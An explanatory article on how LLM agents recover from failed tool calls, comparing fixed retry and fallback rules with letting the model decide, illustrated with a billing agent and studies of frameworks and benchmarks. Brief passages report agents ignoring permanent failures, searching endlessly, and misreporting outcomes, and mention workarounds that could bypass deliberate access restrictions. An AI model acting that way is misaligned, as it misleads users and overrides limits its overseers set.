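# Fixed retry and fallback rules versus model self-recovery in LLM agents

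## What happens when an agent's step fails

A large language model (LLM) produces text in response to text. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop, where the model repeatedly chooses an action, such as querying a database, editing a file or sending a payment, and then reads the result. Any of these actions can fail. Developers can write code in advance that determines what the system does next, such as sending the same request again (a retry) or switching to a prepared substitute (a fallback). Or they can let the model read the error and decide what to do next. Developers often choose fixed rules, although letting the model decide looks more flexible. The choice affects how predictably an agent behaves and how many of its failures it handles well.

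### The agent loop

To run anything, a model must write a request, known as a tool call, that names a function and the arguments to pass to it. An ordinary program around the model, the harness, then carries out the request. The textbook definition of an agentic LLM, from *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), is an LLM plus a harness.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows. The harness sends the model a prompt containing the user's instructions, and the model returns either a message for the user or a tool call. The harness runs any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message instead of a tool call. A single user request can take hundreds of tool calls.

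A plain loop handles a failed call the same way as a successful one. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) stress that the error reaches the model only as text in the conversation, and nothing else happens on failure. They call the first model request that contains the failed result the "decision step". At that point the model can repeat the call, change its arguments, call something else or answer in words. The right choice depends on the error. A service that returns HTTP 503 (temporarily unavailable) may work on a second try, but one that returns 403 because a token is missing will keep refusing the same request.

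### A timeout on a charge, and four places that can respond

A small company's billing agent might make three tool calls in order to bill a customer: first it charges the customer's card, then it records the invoice in the accounts database, and then it emails a receipt.

Suppose the charge times out, meaning that no answer came back within the allowed time. The payment service may never have received the request, may still be working on it, or may have taken the money and lost the connection before it could reply. The payment company Stripe warns in *Advanced error handling* that the sender still doesn't know which of these happened after the connection is restored, so carelessly repeating the request could charge the customer twice.

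The network client, the library that sends the request and waits for the answer, is the first part of the agent that can handle a failure. Stripe's libraries, for example, can resend a failed request automatically, with growing pauses between tries. They attach an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the service make the charge at most once even if the request arrives several times. If a retry succeeds, no error reaches the rest of the agent. The defaults differ between libraries. For its Node.js library, Stripe lists one retry and a timeout of 80 seconds, so two full timeouts would take 160 seconds before an error reached the rest of the agent.

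The harness responds next. In LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents out of connected steps, it follows a fixed order. A retry policy acts first, by default allowing three attempts including the original. If those fail, an error handler runs if the developer wrote one. Otherwise, the exception travels upward. LangChain's *Fault tolerance* gives the case of a payment provider that is still down after six tries, when someone has to mark the order as failed and notify the customer. In the documentation's payment example, the retry policy covers only connection errors, but the failing step raises a general runtime error with the words "payment gateway timeout". The harness therefore goes straight to the handler without retrying. A human reader would call the failure a timeout, but the rule checks only the exception's type.

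The model responds third, but often the failure never reaches it. In Deep Agents, another LangChain product, an exception in a tool halts the run by default. LangChain offers a separate component that converts chosen exceptions into messages for the model. With that component, the billing model would read a message such as "payment request timed out" and could then call the charge again, look up the customer's recent charges first, or tell the user that the payment failed.

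The last resort, and sometimes the best one, is escalation, which means handing the decision to a person. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that an agent pause for confirmation before a financial transaction. The same pause works after a transaction fails, when a billing clerk can check the payment service's dashboard for the charge. In LangGraph, such a pause bypasses both the retry policy and the error handler, so an automatic rule cannot suppress it.

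### How one layer hides a failure from the next

Each layer can handle only the failures that the previous layer passes on. If a harness makes three attempts and its client retries each one once, the client may send six requests while the harness logs only three.

Some designers deliberately hide failures from the model. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a wrapper around an agent's tools that resolves ambiguous states without showing them to the model. This seems sensible for a payment, since the wrapper can check whether it went through and the model has one less thing to get wrong.

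The request to the model is itself a network call, with its own retry behavior that the application's developer may never have checked. *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks* (2026) compares two popular frameworks. Spring AI leaves retries to OpenAI's Java library, which by default allows three retries and has a 60-second limit. LangChain4j uses its own retry loop for ordinary calls but has no retry setting for streaming with its OpenAI client. Moving an agent from one framework to the other therefore changes how it recovers from failed calls, even if nobody has written a retry rule.

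Hiding an error from the model does harm when the model could have fixed the problem. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, separates protocol errors, which the client program catches, from tool execution errors, which go on to the model. Its guidance was ambiguous about where invalid arguments belong. According to MCP's *1303 input validation errors as tool execution errors*, models failed tasks they could have completed, because they never saw what was wrong with their arguments. The proposal classifies all such errors as tool execution errors so that the model sees them. A tool's author can also hide an error by accident. MCP's *Handling errors* warns against returning an error message as an ordinary string, because without the error flag it looks like a successful answer.

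Layers can also report failures that did not occur. In *MCP tool timeout error even though tool calls succeed*, a thread on LiveKit's community forum, a developer described an agent that told its user that calendar actions had failed, even though the events appeared in the calendar. The developer had raised one timeout to 30 seconds, but a second timeout, at another layer, was still at its default of 5 seconds. The same mismatch in the billing agent would cause it to report a bill as unpaid after the customer had paid it.

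### Recovery rules and model self-recovery

A recovery rule is code written in advance that determines what the system does after a given failure. In model self-recovery, the model resolves a failure through its own next actions, with no outside correction.

*CAX-Agent* (2026) compares fixed rules with model self-recovery in one agent, which writes scripts for engineering simulations. When a script fails under the "rule only" setting, the program reads the solver's error log and applies up to four fixed text edits. If the mesh (the grid that divides the simulated part into small elements) fails, the rule doubles the element size, and the system runs the script once more. Under "model only", the model reads the log, diagnoses the failure and rewrites the script.

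For the billing agent, the two responses to the timeout might run as follows.

| | Recovery rule | Model self-recovery |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the response | An exception of a type that the developer listed | Error text in the conversation |
| First action | Resend the charge with the same idempotency key after about half a second | The model chooses; it might search for a recent charge to this customer |
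| If the problem remains | Resend once more, then mark the invoice as unpaid and alert the billing clerk | The model chooses again; it might repeat the charge or report the problem to the user |
| An error that the developer did not foresee | No rule matches, and the run stops or the error passes to another layer | The model still does something, suitable or not |
| When somebody or something settles the action | Before deployment | During the run |

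If no idempotency key is available, the model's search for an earlier charge is a better first step than any action in the rule's column. But the model isn't guaranteed to search.

Few systems rely only on fixed rules or only on model self-recovery. Even in *CAX-Agent*'s "model only" setting, a rule in the harness makes the model continue for up to three more rounds if it tries to stop after a failed simulation. LangChain advises developers to sort failures by who can fix them, with network timeouts and rate limits going to automatic retries, parsing failures to the model, and missing information to a person. Google's agent framework Genkit leaves the sorting to whoever writes the tool. Genkit's *Agent error handling* says the tool should throw an exception when the system cannot safely continue, and return a structured description of the problem when the model can recover.

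A harness can also try fixed rules first and call the model only if they fail. In *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026), the harness holds a map of tools and the routes between them. When a tool fails, the harness sets the weight of every route through it to infinity and computes the next lowest-weight path. It calls the model only when no path to the goal is left. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) similarly treats retrying as one action in a policy that also includes local repair, replanning and escalation. Most designers therefore need to decide which failures to handle with rules and which to send to the model.

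### What "deterministic" means here

Recovery rules, which developers often describe as deterministic, take the same action after the same failure but don't guarantee the same outcome. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) uses a test bed in which a repeated call succeeds half of the time after a timeout and never after a permission error. A rule that allows two retries would act the same way in every run there, but if the retries are independent, it would still leave a quarter of the timeouts unresolved on average.

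The action a fixed rule takes can vary slightly. LangGraph adds a random amount to the pause before each retry by default, though the maximum number of attempts stays fixed. Unpredictability is a more serious problem when a model's judgement triggers the rule. If a model refuses a request, perhaps under a safety policy, Deep Agents can pass the request to a second model. The developer set up that switch in advance, but whether it happens depends on the first model's refusal, and LangChain notes that the second model can refuse as well. Similarly, a billing rule that sends every charge the model finds suspicious to a clerk is only as consistent as the model's judgement of which charges are suspicious.

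Models can also be deterministic, in the narrow sense that an identical request always gives identical output. Woo and colleagues ran theirs in such a mode, and in one of their studies all 630 synthetic conversations that they reran came out the same, token for token. But moving the same error to a different place in the conversation often changed what the model did next, so this kind of determinism is of little use to a designer who cannot foresee the exact conversation in which an error will occur.

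### Predictability and coverage

Predictability and coverage are more useful measures for comparing the approaches. Predictability means that the same failure leads to the same action, within known limits. Coverage is the share of failures that receive a suitable response.

Vendors promote fixed rules as predictable. IBM, for example, presents its per-step error settings in *Handling errors* as a way to handle failure "explicitly and predictably". The small models that Woo and colleagues tested were less predictable. After a temporary error, five of six open models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of the five never did. The sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, repeated it in 98%. Switching models may therefore change how an agent recovers from errors.

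Newer commercial models can be steadier, but not all of them are. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a timed-out call, a valid idempotency key, and an extra key as a distraction. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra key was described as "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was described as "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra got all 40 right. The test used only four tasks and phrasings chosen by the researchers, so it shows that a label can change a model's decision about a retry, but not how often this happens in real systems.

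Fixed rules can miss many of the failures an agent meets. Woo and colleagues wrote a set of rules from the error messages of common programming languages, libraries and protocols, then froze them before testing them on ToolMaze, a benchmark that injects tool failures. The rules gave correct guidance for 29.8% of the explicit errors, wrong guidance for 3.9% and none for 66.3%. They only picked a sentence of advice for the model, so these figures measure how many failures the rules could recognize. The test was also hard because Woo and colleagues had not seen the benchmark's messages when they wrote the rules. When a client program had the exact type of each fault, agents' pass rate on tasks with explicit errors was 17 to 19 percentage points higher than with the general rules. A developer writing rules for three familiar billing tools is much closer to having that exact information.

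A model will reply to any error text, but a reply counts as coverage only if it is suitable. A model that never repeats a temporarily failed call therefore doesn't cover those failures when a repeat is safe. Some failures produce no error, so both approaches miss them. If the charge tool takes $2,000 instead of $200 and returns "success", no rule fires, and the model goes on to record the invoice.

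## Why developers write recovery rules in advance

### When the model itself is unavailable

Model self-recovery needs a working model. If the provider of the billing agent's model has an outage, the harness receives an error instead of a reply, so ordinary code has to wait, try again, switch to another model or stop. Developers will need fixed rules for this case even as models improve.

Working agents contain recovery rules written in advance. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven harnesses, almost all of them for coding agents. Pi, a deliberately small harness, retries a request only if the error matches one of about 40 patterns for temporary failures. If the conversation has outgrown the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in, resending it unchanged would fail again, so Pi shortens it and tries once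 more. OpenCode, another open-source agent, also shortens the conversation in this case and never resends the original request.

A second model can take over from a failed one only if code makes the switch. LangChain has a fallback component that takes an ordered list of models and tries the next one whenever a call fails. When retries run out, its separate retry component for model calls defaults to returning a message with the error details in place of the model's reply. Because that message contains no tool call, it can end the agent loop and leave the error text as the final answer. A developer who would rather stop the run has to change that default.

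None of this applies to a failed charge or database query, because the model is still available and could respond. Developers need other reasons to write rules for tool failures.

### What an extra model turn costs

Developers write recovery rules in advance partly to reduce cost. A retry rule can repeat a failed tool call without the extra model turn that a plain loop would need.

Providers charge for the whole conversation on each turn. Suppose the conversation is 50,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), the model replies with 300 tokens, and the provider charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The extra turn then costs

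(50,000 × $3 + 300 × $15) / 1,000,000 = $0.1545,

or about 15 cents. Almost all of that pays for input, and each additional dollar per million input tokens adds 5 cents. Many providers charge less for text that they processed on an earlier turn and kept in a cache. If cached input cost a tenth of the normal price, the same turn would cost about 2 cents. An agent with 10,000 temporary tool failures a month would therefore spend roughly $1,500 on extra turns without caching, or $200 with it.

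This expense is significant for a high-volume service, but many teams don't consider it a problem. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use and surveyed practitioners about 86 such systems. The interviewed teams called the cost of running a model negligible next to the salaries of the experts it assists. Many teams could also tolerate slow responses. In the survey, 66% of respondents could accept a response time of minutes or longer, and only five of the 20 interviewed teams needed responses in real time, some of them for voice agents. A pause while a model works out how to handle a dropped connection matters more in a phone call than in an overnight billing run.

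### Reading and testing a rule before it runs

A reviewer can read a rule such as "retry a connection error twice, then alert the billing clerk" and object to it before any customer is affected. A programmer can write a test that raises a connection error and checks that exactly those steps follow. The programmer has to run a model many times to learn how it handles the same error, because its response can vary between identical runs.

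Still, developers may not have read the rules they use. LangChain's *Prebuilt middleware* documents a tool-retry component that a developer can add in one line. By default, it covers every tool and retries nearly every type of exception, up to three attempts in total. If the billing agent used these defaults, a timeout could lead the harness to send the charge three times. The rule is predictable but dangerous unless the payment service recognizes repeated requests.

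A rule's behavior can also change when its library is upgraded, even if nobody edits the rule. From version 1.3.16, the same component no longer retries model errors marked "not retryable". Code that an auditor approved under an older version would therefore behave slightly differently after the upgrade, so the audit has to cover the library version as well.

### A limit on the worst case

LangChain warns that a malfunctioning agent can use up a budget within minutes by repeating one tool call or making hundreds of model calls. A retry rule with a maximum number of attempts cannot keep making calls in this way. By default, LangChain's tool retry pauses for 1 second before the first retry and 2 seconds before the second, with each pause varied at random by up to 25%, so it adds at most 3.75 seconds of waiting to the time the attempts take.

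Limits also protect the services that agents call. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations* recommends automatic cutoffs to stop one tool's failure from spreading, and increasingly long pauses between retries to avoid adding to the load on a struggling service. A developer can plan for a thousand agents calling the same service, which a model can't detect if it has access only to its own conversation.

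But developers can set a limit without choosing the recovery action. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, gives the model 90 rounds by default, then one last call to summarize its work. The model chooses what to do within those rounds. Mistral Vibe, Mistral's coding agent, can similarly cap turns, tokens and spending. Even Mini-SWE-Agent, a research agent whose core is about 100 lines long, now stops after a set number of malformed replies in a row. The worst-case argument is therefore a good argument for fixed limits, but a weaker one for fixed responses to each error. These limits also cap only time and money, so they wouldn't prevent an agent from charging the wrong customer once.

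### The case against fixed rules

A rule works only for failures its author foresaw. As the previous section described, a general set of rules did not cover two thirds of the explicit errors in one benchmark. Developers can add rules for other failures, but only after each has happened at least once.

The rules also need maintenance. Pi's list of 40 patterns works only if its patterns match the errors that outside services return, and those services can reword their messages at any time. Pan and colleagues heard that prompts, tests and the code around a model become tied to that model's behavior, and that upgrading the model can break a working agent. One team had to keep older models running alongside the new ones for this reason. But some rules last. The developers of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, kept the same five patterns for detecting a stuck agent when they rebuilt its architecture.

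Rules can also hold back a model that could have managed without them. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, aborts a loop after five identical tool calls. This stops a model that is stuck, but it would also stop one that has good reason to repeat a call, such as an agent checking every minute whether a payment has settled. OpenCode avoids the problem by asking the user what to do after three identical calls. Hermes can halt after eight identical failures, but by default it only adds warnings to the tool results and leaves the correction to the model. Pi doesn't check for repetition, and its documentation describes this as a deliberate choice.

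Barbaste and colleagues described these designs but did not measure how well they perform. The designs show how much their developers expect of current models, but not whether the developers are right.

### Leaving errors to the model

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has argued for giving the model a large part in recovery. Its article *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that sends several others to search for information. Anthropic's engineers found that telling an agent that a tool is failing, and letting it adapt, "works surprisingly well". They argue that nobody can set the steps of a research task in advance, since each finding changes what to look for next. The right response to many failures in such a task can't be set in advance either. If one website is down, the best substitute depends on what the agent was looking for there.

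The engineers combined the model's adaptability with retry logic and regular checkpoints, which are saved states that let an agent resume after a failure instead of starting again. They also had to add explicit guardrails, because early agents sometimes searched the web endlessly for sources that didn't exist.

Anthropic gives no figures for how often its agents recovered, with or without the retry logic. Search also suits self-recovery better than some other tasks, because an agent that responds badly to an error wastes time and tokens. A billing agent that does so can charge somebody twice, so what worked for research may not work for payments. However, the account dates from June 2025 and concerns Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, and newer models may adapt better.

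### What frameworks decide and what they leave to the model

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code all provide ways to respond to failures, so developers don't have to write all of the recovery code themselves. These tools differ in how they divide the work between code and the model.

| Feature | What the code decides | What the model decides |
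|---|---|---|
| ADK: Reflect and Retry | How many failures to allow for each tool, and what guidance to send | How to correct the request |
| LangChain: tool retry | Which exceptions to retry, how often and after what pause | Nothing until the retries run out; then, by default, how to respond to the error |
| LangChain: tool error | Which exceptions the model sees, and in what words | Whether to correct the call, try something else or give up |
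| LangChain: model fallback | Which model to try next | Nothing |
| LangChain: call limits | How many model or tool calls to allow | By default, how to finish after the tool limit; nothing after the model limit |
| OpenAI Agents SDK: tool-error function | What message the model receives, or whether to raise the exception instead | How to respond to the message |
| Claude Code: hook after a failed call | What feedback to add | How to respond to the feedback |

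"Retry" means different things in the first two rows. Google's *Reflect and Retry plugin for ADK* intercepts a tool failure and sends the model structured guidance for correcting its request. By default it allows three retries after the first attempt. LangChain's tool retry resends the same request without consulting the model. If the billing agent used an invalid customer number, Google's version would give the model a chance to correct it, while LangChain's would repeat the mistake. If the connection dropped, Google's version would use a model turn when the request only needed resending.

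Google's plugin also behaves differently in Python and Go. When the retries run out, the Python version raises the original error by default, so the developer's code has to deal with it. The Go version sends the model an instruction to stop using the tool. A team that moved its agent from Python to Go would shift the decision about what to do next from its code to the model, possibly without noticing. Both versions ignore an error inside an otherwise successful result unless the developer asks for such checks.

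LangChain recommends placing its retry component inside its error handler, so that code retries a failed call first and the model receives only the errors that remain. In the documentation's example, the handler passes a `ValueError` from the search tool to the model, with advice to fix the input and retry. Any other exception stops the run. But the example leaves the retry component on its default list of exceptions, which includes `ValueError`, so the harness would send the same bad input three more times, over about seven seconds, before the model could correct it. Another example in the documentation avoids this by retrying only connection errors and timeouts.

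In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a configurable function turns a tool's exception into a message for the model. The developer can replace the message, or turn the function off so that the exception goes to the application's code. The function doesn't indicate whether a failed action took effect. For its separate Agents API, OpenAI tells developers to save the results of functions with side effects, and to check the outcome before running such a function again if no result was saved. The developer is therefore responsible for checking whether a payment went through before retrying it.

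Claude Code offers hooks, which Anthropic describes as commands, web requests, prompts or subagents that run automatically at set points. According to Armadillo, a third-party reference site that checked its list against Anthropic's documentation in March 2026, a hook that runs right after a failed tool call can give feedback but cannot block anything. A hook that runs before a tool call can block it. A developer who wants to prevent a second charge must therefore put the rule in a hook that runs before the next call. A hook can also be a prompt to a language model, so an automatic step may still depend on a model's judgement.

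### What deployed agents do

The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed said they value control, and 16 of the 20 gave their agents a predefined workflow instead of letting them plan freely. One team's agent, which handles insurance approvals for clinicians, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. The teams said they limited their agents to keep them reliable and to let experts supervise them.

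An agent can have a fixed workflow without fixed recovery rules. The insurance agent completes each of its three steps autonomously, so the model may well be handling errors within them. The study didn't count how many teams wrote recovery rules. It drew its participants largely from the researchers' professional networks between April and November 2025, and Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as estimates for all agents.

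Source code shows more directly how agents recover, at least for coding agents. Barbaste and colleagues found that none of the eleven harnesses they studied runs on LangChain, LangGraph or another general-purpose agent framework. Developers of custom agents outside coding often avoid frameworks too, and 17 of Pan and colleagues' 20 case studies used in-house code. Frameworks were more common in the survey, where 61% of respondents used one. Apart from Claude Code's own hooks, the defaults in the table above may therefore have little influence on the most widely used coding agents.

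The harnesses mostly mix fixed rules with model decisions. Aider, an open-source coding agent, checks the model's edits for syntax errors and failed tests. If it finds a problem, it sends the details back to the model, up to three times by default. The code detects problems and limits the number of corrections, and the model works out each correction. Hermes has a similar rule for the end of a task. If the model changed code but there is no new evidence that it checked the change, the harness rejects its final answer and makes it continue.

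Barbaste and colleagues found much less agreement about what to do with a stuck agent. OpenHands checks for its five patterns by default, while Codex has no detector for this, and the March 2026 copy of Claude Code's source that they examined had none either. All three products are successful, so popularity doesn't show which design recovers best.

Performance scores don't show how much recovery code helps, either. Mini-SWE-Agent scores in the same range as much larger harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real software bugs. But the developers reported their own scores and used different models, so the similar results don't establish that elaborate recovery code adds little. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) controls more of these differences by giving three harnesses the same tasks, the same type of sandbox and a 15-minute limit. The harnesses still differ in their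 retry logic, their tools and the way they load files, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of retries.

To isolate that effect, researchers would have to run the same agent on the same failures with and without a recovery handler. In October 2026, Woo and colleagues searched for controlled evaluations of the handlers from Google, LangChain, OpenAI and Anthropic, and found none. Companies may have run such tests privately, but 15 of the 20 teams in Pan and colleagues' interviews had no benchmark set for evaluating their agents. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between live versions. Teams can use these methods to see that an agent has improved, but they can rarely tell whether a particular retry rule was the cause.

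## Matching the response to the kind of failure

A response that fixes one kind of failure can be useless or harmful for another, so a designer has to sort failures by kind before writing rules for them. The billing agent can encounter at least six kinds.

| Kind of failure | Example | Suitable response | Harm from a wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient failure | The accounts database returns 503 because it is overloaded | Wait, then send the same request again | Stopping abandons a task that a second try would have finished |
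| Correctable arguments | The model writes the amount as "two hundred", but the tool needs a number | Correct the argument and call again | Resending the same request fails every time |
| Access refused | The email service returns 403 because the agent has no permission to send | Stop and tell someone who can grant access | Retrying wastes time, and a workaround may break a restriction that somebody set on purpose |
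| Unclear error | "File not found": the path may be wrong, or nobody has created the file yet | Find out more, for example by listing the folder | Any fixed response is wrong some of the time |
| Ambiguous write | The charge times out and may have gone through | Check for the charge, or resend it with the same idempotency key | A plain retry may charge the customer twice |
| Silent failure | The currency tool returns last month's rate and reports success | Compare the result with another source or a known limit | The wrong rate ends up on the invoice |

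Woo and colleagues use the first four kinds in their experiments and call them transient, fixable, unrecoverable and ambiguous. Ambiguous writes and silent failures need separate rows because reading the reply more carefully doesn't reveal what happened outside the agent.

The error message alone isn't enough to identify the kind of failure. If an agent gets "Request timed out" while looking up an invoice, the failure is transient, and the lookup is safe to repeat. The same message after a charge indicates an ambiguous write, because the charge may already have gone through. A rule therefore has to depend on both the tool and the error.

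### Why one rule doesn't suit every failure

The simplest rule is to retry after every error. This works when a database is overloaded, but it also resends bad input, as LangChain's default tool retry does. Stopping at every error is safer for payments, but it abandons tasks that would have succeeded after a short wait. Replanning, where the agent starts again with a new plan, can handle more kinds of failure, but it may discard finished work to fix one bad argument.

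Both mistakes occur in widely used software. *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks* tested Spring AI and LangChain4j against a model provider scripted to fail. When LangChain4j was streaming a reply, it passed a single server error straight to the application, although a retry would probably have worked. For ordinary calls, it sent the same request three times when the provider's successful reply wasn't valid JSON, the expected data format. The provider had already done the work each time, so an application could be charged for three replies without receiving any.

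Models make similar mistakes when they choose the response themselves. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) give examples from their ToolMaze benchmark in *When Tools Fail*. In one task, a tool that adjusts the temperature failed temporarily. One model called it again and finished the task, while another skipped it and never completed the required steps. In another task, a tool failed permanently. One model stopped, as the benchmark required, while another kept calling the later tools in the sequence.

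### Status codes and exception types

Code can often identify the kind of failure from the HTTP status code, the three-digit number in a web service's reply. *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks* treats failed connections, missing replies, 429 (too many requests), 408 (request timeout) and all codes in the 500s as transient. It treats 401 and 403 as refused access and the other codes in the 400s as errors in the request. The code retries only the transient failures.

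Some status codes are less informative than this scheme implies. Woo and colleagues left 404 (not found) out of their rules because services use it for both temporary and permanent conditions. A reply with code 200 (success) can also be broken. Both Java frameworks passed on a truncated streamed reply as if it were complete, and Spring AI turned a reply containing no answers into an empty answer.

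If no reply arrives, there is no error code to read. In one scenario the scripted provider hung for 5 seconds, and in another it worked normally but took 8.5 seconds to send the first piece of its answer. With a 3-second limit, the retry code retried the slow provider twice and gave up after about 10 seconds. With a 10-second limit, it received the whole answer on the first attempt, but it would also wait through the 5-second hang instead of retrying. No single limit handles both cases well, because a hung provider and a slow one look the same until the first data arrives.

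Programs usually represent failures as exceptions, and developers decide how finely to classify them. *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source framework for agents that run on small models. The framework has nine main error classes. A rejected API key (the credential for a model provider) stops the run at once, while a temporary provider failure leads to a retry. Tool failures are divided much less finely. A single class covers tools that crash, time out or return invalid output, and the suggested responses are to retry, skip the tool or use a fallback. A payment charge that timed out would fall into this class, but none of the three responses would be safe without further checks.

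### What MCP's error fields leave out

A tool's author usually knows more about a failure than the program that called the tool, and can pass this knowledge on in typed fields. These are fixed slots in the reply that a program can read without interpreting sentences. MCP provides an error flag for tool failures and numeric codes for protocol errors. *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (Mehan, 2026) measured how much a program can learn from the flag and codes.

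Mehan drew 54 code repositories at random from several categories in MCP's public registry. Fifteen advertised a remote server, and ten of those servers responded. Mehan then provoked 21 failures by harmless means, mainly by calling nonexistent tools and sending arguments of the wrong type. For each failure, Mehan recorded what a program could work out from the typed fields alone, and what it could work out if something also interpreted the message text.

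| What the reply reveals | Typed fields alone | With the message text |
|---|---|---|
| That the call failed | 18 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| The general response needed, such as correcting the request or waiting | 8 | 19 |
| The specific cause | 0 | 19 |
| Which argument, tool or credential to fix | 0 | 18 |
| A complete corrected request | 0 | 0 |
| When, and whether, it is safe to repeat the call | 0 | 0 |

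The typed fields did not show three failures because the servers reported them as successes and mentioned the problem only in the text. The eight failures whose typed fields indicated only a general response all had the code −32602 (invalid parameters). Servers used this code for five calls to nonexistent tools and three calls with bad arguments, so a program could determine that the request needed changing but not whether the tool name or the arguments were wrong.

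The other ten failures carried only the error flag, which did not indicate how to respond. This is a drawback of the MCP proposal to report all invalid arguments as tool execution errors. The change gives the model text it can act on, but removes the numeric code that an ordinary program could have used.

Mehan also examined 12 places in the servers' source code that build error replies. All 12 put the explanation in text, and five of those texts contained JSON. A client written for one such server could parse its JSON, but another server might use a different format.

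The audit probably understates how useful typed fields are, because Mehan deliberately looked only at the reply. A real client also has the original request and usually a list of the server's tools, so it could easily tell a nonexistent tool from a bad argument. But the list wouldn't help with a timeout, a rate limit or a partly completed write, which are the failures where a program most needs to know whether retrying is safe. Mehan avoided provoking these failures on other people's servers. The audit covers 21 failures from ten servers, all judged by one person, so it is better evidence that MCP's design has gaps than of how common each gap is.

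Other standards separate the information for programs from the information for people. gRPC, a system for calls between programs, has a fixed set of status codes and a separate configuration that lists which of them to retry. HTTP's standard format for describing problems pairs a machine-readable type with an explanation for people. Under that standard, programs should not parse the explanation.

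### Reading the message text

When typed fields are missing, a program can search the message for familiar words. Woo and colleagues built a system that does this in two stages. It first decides whether a result is an error. It relies on an explicit error flag if there is one, and otherwise checks whether the text starts with a standard error phrase, such as the opening line of a Python error report. It ignores error words in the middle of a result, because an agent may be reading a log file or test output that contains them.

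The system then searches the first 4 kilobytes of the message for phrases that identify the kind of failure. "Permission denied" and "Forbidden" mean the agent cannot fix the problem, "Too Many Requests" and "Service Unavailable" mean a transient failure, and "must not be empty" means the arguments need correcting. The system checks for unrecoverable failures before transient ones, so a message that contains both "Forbidden" and "Service Unavailable" doesn't lead to a retry.

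Woo and colleagues deliberately left out some phrases, such as "not available", which could describe a server that is restarting or a product that no longer exists. They also treat a timeout inside a command the agent ran as unclear, since a command that was too slow once will often be too slow again. These choices reduce mistakes but leave more errors unlabeled.

Word matching also depends on the language, since the English phrases in these lists wouldn't match an error message in Polish. A language model could read that message, but using one to classify errors brings back the extra model turn and variable judgement that rules are meant to avoid.

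### The self-healing orchestrator

In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Suresh Babu and Agrawal use one loop to recognize failures and respond to them. Despite the name, their orchestrator, the part of the harness that directs the agent's steps, doesn't rely on the model to work out how to recover. In their tests, a fixed table links each kind of failure to suitable actions. If the billing agent's customer lookup timed out, the loop would run as follows.

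1. A monitor picks up a signal that something went wrong, in this case the timeout. Other signals include a reply in the wrong format and an action that the agent keeps repeating without progress.
2. A classifier infers the kind of failure from the signal and the history of the run. Here it would infer that the tool is slow or unavailable.
3. The policy chooses an action that the remaining recovery budget allows. For a timeout, it would start with a retry after a pause.
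4. A verifier checks the result. If the verifier rejects it, the rejection becomes a new signal and the loop starts again.
5. The system deducts the action from the budget, even if the action failed.

Suresh Babu and Agrawal write the policy as

R = π(S, x, C, B).

The policy π chooses the recovery action R based on the state of the run S, the observed signal x, the inferred kind of failure C and the remaining budget B. The state includes the task, the plan and the results so far.

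The same failure can lead to different actions, depending on what is left in the budget. The budget has separate counters for retries, new plans, substitute tools and switches to a stronger model, as well as limits on time and cost. After a first timeout, the policy might retry the customer lookup. If the retry counter has reached zero, it might use an equivalent tool or make a new plan that doesn't need the lookup. The policy prefers small repairs to large ones, so it tries correcting an argument before replanning the task. When the budget doesn't allow any more repairs, the system returns a partial answer with a warning if that is safe, and otherwise stops or escalates to a person.

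The table lists eight kinds of failure, including out-of-date information and sources that contradict each other, but has no row for refused access or ambiguous writes. Suresh Babu and Agrawal say that users can add kinds of failure, and that tools that make purchases or change accounts need more cautious treatment. The version they tested would therefore be incomplete for a billing agent.

### How well the orchestrator performed

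For their main test, Suresh Babu and Agrawal wrote 100 tasks that used simulated tools, such as a customer lookup and a shipping calculator. The tools always gave the same answer when they worked. They injected seven types of fault into the runs, with a chance of up to 50% at each eligible step, and ran each method 1,800 times.

| Share of tasks completed | Retry only | Full replanning | Self-healing |
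|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 94.5% | 93.8% | 98.8% |
| Fault rates from 0 to 30% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 99.6% |
| Fault rates of 40% and 50% | 86.7% | 85.2% | 97.3% |
| Separate test, one recovery attempt | 85.3% | 88.2% | 94.0% |
| Separate test, two recovery attempts | 93.8% | 94.3% | 97.8% |
| Separate test, five recovery attempts | 99.2% | 99.3% | 100.0% |

Plain retry finished within about a point of the orchestrator at the lower fault rates, and few real services fail on 40% of calls. With two attempts, plain retry almost matched the orchestrator with one. The orchestrator also made 45% more calls per task, counting calls to tools, the planner and the verifier. For an agent that only looks things up, a developer could reasonably allow one more retry instead of building a classifier.

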